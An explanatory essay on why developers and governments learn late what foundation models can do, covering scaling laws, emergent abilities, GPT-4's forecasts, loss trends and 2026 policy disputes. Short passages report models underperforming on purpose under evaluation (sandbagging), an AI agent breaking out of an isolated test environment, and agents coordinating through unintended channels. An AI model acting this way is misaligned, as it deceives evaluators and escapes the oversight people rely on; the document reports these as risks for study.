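# Why governments and AI developers are often late to see what foundation models can do

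## What it means to anticipate a model's capabilities, and who knows what when

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data, much of it text from the internet, and that people can then use or adapt for many tasks. The best known are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The developer sets up a training process and supplies data and a very large amount of calculation (compute), rather than programming each skill, and so has to find out afterwards what the model can do. Developers have often found that a model can do more than they expected, and governments have usually learned of this even later.

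In this field, a capability is something a model can do when someone prompts it well and gives it suitable tools and enough computing time. Anticipating a capability means predicting what a model will be able to do, roughly when, and with how much help, precisely enough for someone to prepare. This is much harder than predicting that next year's models will be better than this year's.

General improvement is fairly predictable. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that link a model's compute, data and size to its loss, the average error it makes in predicting the next piece of text. But loss is a poor guide to particular skills. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) summarised what researchers, mostly at private laboratories, then believed. It compared training a record-sized model to "buying a mystery box", because the laboratory can be confident of getting valuable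 new abilities but can say little about which ones or what precautions they will require. The evidence came partly from BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 language tasks. Overall scores tended to rise as models grew, but scores on single tasks might rise gradually, jump, stay flat, fluctuate or even fall. Often a model consistently failed at a task that another model, trained the same way at five or ten times the scale, did well.

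Three years later, researchers still could not reliably predict when specific capabilities would emerge, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report adds that experts disagree about how unpredictable leaps in capability are.

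### The life of a model

Bengio and colleagues divide a model's development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. Tracking who knows what is easier with a slightly different division that makes planning, internal use and outside testing separate stages.

A developer first decides how much compute to buy, how large to make the model, and how much data to gather. Senior leaders make these decisions because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. At this point the company knows its budget and, from scaling laws, roughly what loss the model will reach. Government officials may know that a data centre is being built, because companies announce such projects, and may learn of a planned training run if a rule or agreement requires the company to report it.

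The next stage is pretraining, in which the training software shows the model text piece by piece, has it predict what follows, and adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the right continuation more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer watches the loss fall and can try out unfinished copies along the way, while officials ordinarily see none of this.

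In post-training, the developer refines the pretrained model with good examples to imitate and with rewards for helpful answers or for correct results in mathematics and code. Staff alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, so this is when a company first gets a detailed picture of its model's skills. Bengio and colleagues note that developers by now know the training data, the safety problems that arose along the way, and the scores on internal tests, while outsiders mostly do not. They also observe that a growing share of the improvement comes from post-training and from extra computing time when the model is used. An official who knows only the size of the pretraining run can therefore infer less about the finished model than was possible a few years ago.

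Many companies then use the model internally, on their own code and research, before or instead of releasing it. Developers learn things from this internal deployment that tests miss, because real work is longer and messier than test tasks. Bengio and colleagues single out internally deployed systems as the ones the public and policymakers understand least, and these models can be stronger than anything on sale. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by late 2026 many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely.

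Outside testing gives officials their first direct look at what a model can do. The two main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI dates from 2023. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), called it "little-known" and described a system of voluntary submission. There is apparently more scrutiny than the public record suggests. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, the US code-breaking service, also examines unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei named no source for this. If the report is right, what officials know depends heavily on where they work. A specialist at the NSA may be well informed about a model that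 the people who regulate hospitals or banks have never heard of.

When a model is released to customers, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that describes how it trained and tested the model. Most officials learn of a capability then, at the same time as everyone else, including people who would misuse it.

What a model can do keeps changing after its release, even when its weights do not. Users find better prompts, connect the model to a web browser, a memory or a programming environment, let it run for longer, or train it further on their own data. A company that hosts its model can watch for some of this in its usage records. If it lets people download the weights, it has no such records for the copies they run themselves, and it cannot recall those copies.

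### Two gaps, and a clock

Knowledge of a model's abilities can be delayed in two ways, and remedies for one may do nothing for the other. In the discovery gap, a model has an ability that its developer has not discovered. Anthropic experienced this with Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill jumped although nobody had trained the model for it. In the reporting gap, the developer knows about an ability but the government does not, or the one government office that knows has not passed the information on.

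Companies can leave gaps in what they report to governments without acting in bad faith. Bengio and colleagues grant that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, such as protecting trade secrets and the security of the model. Governments can also know things that companies don't. A government tester can find an ability that the developer missed, and a code-breaking agency is better placed than any AI company to judge how much damage a new piece of mathematics could do.

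A delay becomes a problem when it leaves too little warning time, which is the time between someone having good evidence of a capability and that capability reaching users or attackers. If the evidence arrives on date E and the capability gets out on date T, the warning time is T − E. Whoever has to respond is behind when T − E is smaller than R, the time a useful response takes. An official who feels overwhelmed, or who knows much less than the company's engineers, can therefore still be in time.

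An invented example shows the effect of the two gaps. Suppose a developer finds on 1 March that its new model can break into a common kind of hospital software, and plans to release the model on 1 June. The developer has 92 days and needs 30 to build and test a filter, so it has enough time. It informs the government on 15 May, which leaves officials 17 days, but hospitals need 60 to install a repair. This shortfall is due entirely to the reporting gap, because officials would also have had 92 days if they had heard on 1 March. Now suppose the developer notices the ability only on 25 May. Everyone has a week at most, and only better testing or a later release would have given them more time, because even under the strictest duty to report, the developer would have had nothing to report earlier.

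Some parties learn of a capability months before others, as happened with encryption in late 2026. According to VandeHei, at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI, in private conversations that began in the summer, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA issued a public warning only at the start of December. By the measure above, its officials did well, because they had months of notice of an ability that no attacker is known to have. A bank that has to replace its encryption had no warning until December. The conversations were kept private because intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, but the secrecy left everyone else with less time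 to prepare.

A rule can also create warning time. VandeHei and Allen reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put several proposals to Congress in November 2026, including a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The pause would delay T without improving anyone's foresight.

### Abilities that surface late

The discovery gap exists because finding out what a model can do takes work. Researchers call this work elicitation, which means drawing out an ability through prompts, tools, further training or longer running time. The standard example is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020.

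OpenAI used roughly 20,000 times as much compute on GPT-3 as on the first model in the series, with little change to the design. Bowman names two behaviours that set GPT-3 apart from its predecessors. The first was few-shot learning, in which the model picks up a task from a handful of worked examples in the prompt. Researchers appear to have discovered how well this worked on practical tasks only after training had ended. The second was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps before answering. GPT-3 did better on hard problems when asked to do this than when asked for an immediate answer, which was often wrong. By Bowman's account, people discovered this several months after GPT-3 had gone into broad public use.

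The trick works because a model of this kind produces text one piece at a time and can do only a limited amount of calculation for each piece. If it answers immediately, it has to reach the answer within that limit. Writing out the steps lets it do more calculation and use each intermediate result in the next step. Bengio and colleagues cite the addition of large numbers, at which models improved sharply and suddenly when people prompted them to go step by step.

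GPT-3's weights did not change between its release and the discovery, and any customer could have typed the request. In the terms used above, the warning time was negative, because the capability reached users months before anyone had evidence of it. This did no harm, since the capability was reasoning through school-level problems. If it had been an ability to attack power stations, the same delay could have done serious harm, and a government could not have learned of the ability by inspecting OpenAI's files, because they contained no evidence of it.

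No test can prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that passes has shown that it can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task with the prompts, tools, running time and number of attempts it was given. Proving that it cannot would mean ruling out every method anyone might ever try, and a tester tries only some of them. Bengio and colleagues write, more cautiously, that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given dangerous task. They add a complication that GPT-3 did not present, which is that newer models can often distinguish a test from real use. In experiments, researchers have seen models perform worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which people in the field call sandbagging.

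Testers who can't get a model to do something can honestly say only that people with a certain level of skill and access tried for a certain number of weeks and failed. That may be quite good evidence, and much better than a score alone. How reassuring it is depends on how hard they tried and how much better the tools will be in a year.

Running time is the clearest example of why it is hard to say whether a model can do something. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results for s1, a research model from 2025. The same model scored substantially higher on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions when its makers let it compute for longer before answering. A more recent and more serious example is again the encryption work. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could if they used enough compute. An evaluation with an ordinary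 compute budget would record a failure, but a state with a large enough data centre might get a different result. Any statement of what a model can do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much compute is needed.

The same weakness in measurement that delays the discovery of real abilities can also lead people to announce abilities that models do not have. Many models' training data includes questions from well-known tests, which inflates their scores, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which systems perform well in controlled settings but less well in real ones. An official who took every high score at face value would prepare for dangers that do not exist.

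### Who says they are behind

Bengio and colleagues explain the officials' side most fully. They write that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. They call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in the wrong rules and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. They also write that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

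Their own review was soon out of date. It appeared in February 2026 and drew on research published before December 2025. It listed things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including independently carrying out projects that take several days and solving mathematical problems that require novel insight. VandeHei and Allen reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. After the review's first edition, in January 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to issue an update between editions because a yearly report could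 not keep up.

Kanishka Narayan, who is responsible for AI in the British government, has spoken more plainly about this than any other minister. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026, Narayan (2026) cited AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and added that the most recent models were substantially above even that trend. He also described incidents that summer in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) did things their operators had not foreseen. One agent used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another incident, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. AISI was among the organisations that had to report an incident, so the government's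 own specialists had experienced the discovery gap themselves.

Three weeks later Narayan said that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). In terms of warning time, he was asking for a smaller R, meaning that countries should respond faster if notice will always be short. But he also told Parliament that known security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, which makes them partly a failure to use what people already knew. And he thought that getting from today's risks to human extinction takes "quite significant and severe" loops of logic.

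Among developers, Amodei has gone furthest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likened political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September 2026, he extended the complaint to his own industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that the prevention of risks "has time to keep up". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI followed on 30 November by calling for shared limits on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence. Their memo is weaker evidence for the present question than Amodei's essay, because it concerns whether people could control a far more intelligent system, which they might fail to do even if they had predicted its every skill.

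### What the companies gain from alarm

Many people are sceptical of these statements. A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising its power. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried in September 2026 noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public and that congressional elections were close. Experts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own supervision. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war.

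In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei was asking everyone to slow down while he was winning the race and his company was advertising a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the competitors write the rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, criticizes Amodei's plan from the opposite side because he wants fewer rules. VandeHei and Allen report that he called the plan "regulatory capture", since large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small firms cannot. Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax designed to help China.

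Anthropic replied to the Associated Press that it had been asking for regulation for several years, well before any share sale. OpenAI replied that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that people accuse his company of hype and regulatory capture when it gives such warnings.

A company can profit from a warning that is true, so the profit motive alone is little reason to dismiss it. The motive is still a reason to prefer evidence that the companies do not control, such as AISI's measurements of hacking skill and its admission of its own incident. Companies often claim both that a model is astonishingly strong and that it did something they had not foreseen. The second claim does not flatter them as the first does, and the summer's incidents drew considerable criticism of the companies for failing to police themselves.

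The sceptics' strongest objection is to the phrase "faster than expected". VandeHei's account of the encryption work relies on it, but gives no figure for what the laboratories had expected and doesn't say when they had expected it. Without a forecast written beforehand, an outsider cannot tell whether a developer was really surprised or found it convenient to say so.

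## GPT-4: what could be predicted before training ended

OpenAI wrote down some forecasts in advance for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes two of them, one for the model's loss and one for its score on a programming test. Both were accurate but narrow, and neither covered the abilities that made the news that spring.

OpenAI had a practical reason to try to predict GPT-4's results before training ended. Engineers tune a small model by training it many times with different settings, but a run the size of GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat that way. OpenAI therefore needed methods that behaved the same way at every size, so that it could choose settings on small models and rely on them for the large one. If the methods worked, GPT-4's results would lie on a curve drawn through the results of much smaller models.

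### The forecast of loss

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate loss. A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a test text, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three correct tokens, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77.

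OpenAI fitted a scaling law of this form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss, C is the compute used in training, and a, b and c are constants found by the fit. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. Someone who begins "I really like" might say "cheese" next, or one of many other words.

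Suppose, for illustration, that b is −0.1 and the part of the loss that compute can remove is now 1.00. Ten times the compute brings it down to 0.79, a hundred times to 0.63, a thousand times to 0.50 and ten thousand times to 0.40. Each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of what is left, so each reduction is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much compute.

OpenAI based its forecast on small models trained with the same method as GPT-4 and at most 1/10,000 of its compute. It made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results from it. OpenAI measured loss on code from its internal files, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve. Such accuracy is difficult because small errors in b grow when the curve is extended this far. In the invented example, a forecaster who estimated b at −0.09 would predict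 a removable loss of 0.44 instead of 0.40.

Outsiders could not repeat the prediction because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data. The graph it published showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

### The forecast of a programming score

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so OpenAI also tried to predict results on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. For each problem, the model writes a Python function, and a computer checks it by running it. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work.

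This time the smaller models had used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, and the fitted relationship was:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

E means the average over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm of a perfect pass rate is zero, so in the formula the average rises towards zero as compute grows. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It registered its predictions before training finished. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected.

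The formula predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, but a planner would want the expected number of solved problems, so someone still has to convert the forecast. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%.

A more serious limit is that the fit cannot include problems a small model never solves, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The method therefore works for skills that small models already have, if only slightly. If a small model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success and having nothing to extrapolate from. Small models are likely to succeed this rarely at the tasks that worry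 governments most, such as breaking into well-defended software.

OpenAI also reported a task on which the trend in earlier models pointed in the wrong direction. The task, Hindsight Neglect, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks at which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, whatever the result. Suppose a man accepts a 90% chance of losing 100 dollars and a 10% chance of winning 50, and he wins. The bet was a bad one, since he would lose 85 dollars on average, but a model that judges by the outcome approves of it. OpenAI's earlier models had become worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 did far better than its predecessors.

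The exam results were just as uneven. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of human candidates on a simulated American bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the 10th. The calculus grade rose from 1 to 4 out of 5, but the English literature grade stayed at 2, and on one school mathematics contest GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5, with 30 out of 150 against 36. OpenAI published no forecast for any of these exams, and it is hard to see how a formula for average loss could have predicted this pattern.

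GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the safety document that OpenAI attached to the report. OpenAI's staff and the outside experts it recruited therefore had about seven months with the model before the public saw it. No law required OpenAI to tell a government anything in that time. The public learned of the predictions and the results on the same day, and had to trust OpenAI that the predictions came first. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same. If OpenAI had deposited its GPT-4 predictions with a government office, officials would have had some notice of the model's programming skill, but none of its performance in law.

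### Predictable loss, unpredictable skills

A year earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) had described this combination as a basic property of large models in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Most of them, including Dario Amodei, worked at Anthropic. They argued that a developer can forecast a model's general performance from its compute, data and size, but not its specific skills.

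They explained that loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and any one skill affects only a tiny part of it. They compared this to weather, where the average temperature for a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. Suppose that one token in a million in the test text is the answer to a three-digit sum. If the probability a model gives those answers rises from 10% to 100%, its overall loss falls by 0.0000023, which is too little to notice on a loss curve even though the model has learned to add.

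In three published results, performance rose sharply as models got larger. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got fewer than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Gopher, a model from DeepMind, scored 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, while its small versions scored under 30%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A Google model for writing programs improved from 6% to 13% when its size roughly doubled, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase.

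These jumps may be less sudden than they look. Addition scores rose from 8% to 80% between two models, the larger of which had thirteen times as many parameters, and Gopher was about forty times the size of the next-largest model in its family. With so few sizes tested, a steep but gradual improvement can look abrupt. The difference may not matter much to a company that trains only a few sizes, because it encounters the new ability all at once either way.

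Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that people can type anything into a language model, so some of its abilities remain unknown until somebody happens to type the right thing, as with GPT-3's reasoning. They described AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on GPT-3, whose players worked out how to make it discuss any subject. In their own experiment, they found that language models became better at recommending products as they grew, with hardly any access to training data for that purpose. A developer can fit and extrapolate a curve only for skills it has thought to measure.

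Ganguli and colleagues noted that reliable scaling laws still make it safer to invest in a larger model, even if investors can't predict which specific capabilities they will get from what Bowman called a "mystery box".

### Sudden abilities or strict scoring?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the term "emergent" for these jumps. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collects dozens of cases in which performance stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose.

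Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method creates most of the jumps. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring methods, one that gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens it got wrong, the improvement became gradual. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

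The argument rests on simple arithmetic. If an answer is ten tokens long and each token is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^10. The table adds a longer answer for comparison.

| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answer fully right | Hundred-token answer fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | practically 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
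| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the model goes from usually failing the ten-token task to nearly always passing it. On the hundred-token task, almost all the improvement comes at the very end of that range, though the model itself improves gradually in both cases.

The example shows that a sharp rise in a score is not by itself evidence of a sharp change in the model, though some observed jumps may still reflect one. It also makes the simplifying assumption that errors are independent. Real models sometimes correct an error, and sometimes make one that ruins everything after it.

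Strict marking can still be appropriate. A program written to break into a computer can have 95% of its characters right and still not work. The all-or-nothing score therefore measures the danger to that computer, while the gradual score is useful as an early sign that the danger is approaching. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. They noted that loss on the tasks often improved while accuracy was still at chance, but objected that this did not let anyone predict the model size at which accuracy would rise.

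That objection still has force. A forecaster could calculate the score from the model's future accuracy per token, but would need to know that accuracy precisely. The difference between 0.95 and 0.97 changes the score from 60% to 74% on the ten-token task, and from 0.6% to 5% on the hundred-token task. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that many abilities which look sudden grow gradually. This is encouraging for forecasters, but they must still choose the right tasks to measure, because a gradual improvement that nobody is measuring will come as a surprise.

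### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Gopher's jump on MMLU does not fit the ten-token explanation, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines this case. "Downstream" means performance on tasks, as opposed to loss on general text. The paper traces how a model's probabilities are turned into a score, and finds that the score is less closely related to compute than the probabilities are.

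The model assigns a probability to everything it could write next, including text that is not among the listed answers. The logarithm of the probability it gives the correct answer follows compute fairly closely. The tester converts this logarithm into a probability, keeps only the listed choices, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. The tester then gives one point for each question where the correct choice has the highest probability, and averages the points over all the questions.

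Rescaling causes the problem because it makes the result depend on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 5% to the correct answer and 2% to each of three wrong answers. After rescaling, the correct answer has 5/11, or 45%, and the model gets the point. A larger model assigns 10% to the correct answer, 12% to one wrong answer, and 1% to each of the other two. Its probability for the correct answer is twice as high, but rescaling turns it into 10/24, or 42%, and the model gets no point. The larger model may have learned a popular misconception that the small one had not.

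A forecaster therefore has to predict how probability will move among specific wrong answers, which is much more erratic than the steady growth in the probability of the correct answer. Averaging over many questions smooths out some of this, but not reliably, because a larger model may pick up the same sort of misconception on many questions at once. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found this across five families of models and twelve well-known tests. They hoped their result would help in designing tests whose scores are easier to extrapolate. The obvious way to do so is to track the probability of the correct answer directly, as OpenAI in effect did when it predicted the logarithm of a pass rate.

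### Later attempts

Meta used a version of this approach for Llama 3, whose largest model had 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes a two-step forecast. The team first used compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into a percentage of correct answers. The forecast spanned four orders of magnitude in compute and only slightly underestimated the final score. However, the team drew the curve using results from its older Llama 2 models, which already did reasonably well on such questions. When an ability is new, a developer has no such older models to use.

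The successes may also be unrepresentative, since developers have more reason to publish a forecast that worked. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed a wider set of results, collected by other researchers, and found that performance on a task followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. In the others, scores fell as models grew, rose and fell by turns, jumped, fluctuated too much to interpret, or showed no trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also change the pattern completely, so a formula that worked for one developer may fail for another that uses different data.

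A figure of 39% means that a developer with a good set of tests could forecast the results of a useful minority of them. But the developer would have to know beforehand which ones, and nobody has published a dependable way to tell.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

All of these forecasts concern pretraining, which was a reasonable focus in 2023. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, and concluded that the abilities the exams measured came mainly from pretraining.

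This changed with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The scores appear to come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. If so, the 22-point difference is worth about sixteen months of progress, since the research group Epoch AI has estimated that the best models gain 16.6 points a year on the index. An official who received only the loss figures would not have seen this gain.

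*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) makes a wider comparison, covering 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured how well the pretrained model underneath each one predicted text (its loss). Among models with the same loss, he estimated that capability rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise for the best downloadable models overall. The uncertainty range for that share is 35% to 75%. By this estimate, about half of recent progress did not show up in pretraining loss. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies' closed models, and if those companies could no longer improve their pretraining, they would presumably work harder on everything else.

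To some extent, developers can forecast gains from reinforcement learning as OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 processor-hours to compare training methods. Performance tended to follow an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. With a stable method, they could fit the curve to the early part of a run and predict the rest, up to 100,000 processor-hours. They predicted success on held-out problems of the kind the model was practising. The curve does not predict whether practice at mathematics would also make a model better at, say, finding flaws in software.

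The curve also depends on the training method. In a discussion of OpenAI's reasoning models, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cites research in which performance improved more than twice as steeply with compute under one training algorithm as under another. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the graph the paper discusses, and outsiders had only a few points from which to estimate the slope. A developer that changes its algorithm between models must fit a new curve, and outsiders may not know about the change.

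### OpenAI's record of loss, 2022 to 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave outsiders figures they had lacked for the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most techniques in modern AI use an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and that progress in prediction is therefore the thing to track. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.77 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.2. Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards, and acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

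Two days later METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates and fits two straight lines. All the models were measured on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own files. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a new model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

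The scaling law used in GPT-4's forecast would suggest the opposite. In the invented example above, successive tenfold increases in compute reduced the loss by 0.21, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10. If a company multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, its yearly gains shrink in the same way, because each increase removes the same fraction of whatever removable loss is left. To keep the gains steady, the company would have to multiply its compute by a larger factor each year.

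The formula also implies that, if the scaling law stays the same, the yearly fall in loss is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which compute grows in a year. For loss to fall seven times as fast, a company that had been multiplying its compute by 4 each year would have to multiply it by 4^7, or about 16,000, which no company can do. But if its pretraining compute had been growing by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the new factor would be 1.5^7, or about 17, which a company with new data centres and some better methods might manage for a short time.

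The low starting rate may therefore explain much of the result. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that in Pachocki's figures GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman had described a model of about March 2026, code-named Spud, as the combined result of two years of research. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time to apply the accumulated improvements and use computing capacity that was already available.

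gw offered this as the explanation to beat, without claiming to have proved it. It has a testable consequence, which is that the fall in loss should slow down once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If something more lasting is responsible, such as AI systems that find better training methods, the fall should continue. Pachocki thinks a burst of such discoveries could come as early as 2027.

Some of the acceleration could also come from how loss was measured. OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the figures are adjusted for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test text was small. Mowshowitz doubts that this accounts for the pattern. Ord also objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, and that newer models train on more code than older ones. Ivanov's results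 weaken that last objection somewhat, because they hardly changed whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, though he tested different companies' models.

Raschka asked for the same graph with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would resolve much of the dispute. A scaling law relates loss to compute, so a graph against dates cannot show whether OpenAI moved faster along its old curve or found a better one. A government would want to know which, because money and chips limit movement along the curve, and it can observe both from outside.

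Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and one of Ganguli's co-authors in 2022, agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stressed that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic fears a limit on pretraining loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

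Even a perfect record of predicting loss would leave open the question that Ganguli and colleagues raised. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where." That is a little too strong about the whole field, because OpenAI's HumanEval forecast did tie one modest skill to compute, but it seems right for nearly everything else.

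Knowledge gained during training can stay inside a company for months. Cotra and Denain date the change of pace to February 2026, based on release dates, and OpenAI could watch the loss fall during training, before those releases. The public did not hear about it until late November, at least nine months later, though OpenAI may have told officials privately before then. If it had sent them a forecast at the start of each large training run, like the one it made for itself with GPT-4, they would have known that an unusually strong model was coming. They would still have needed to test the model to find out whether it was unusually good at law, mathematics or breaking into computers.

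## Forecasting tournaments and trend lines: how outside predictions fared

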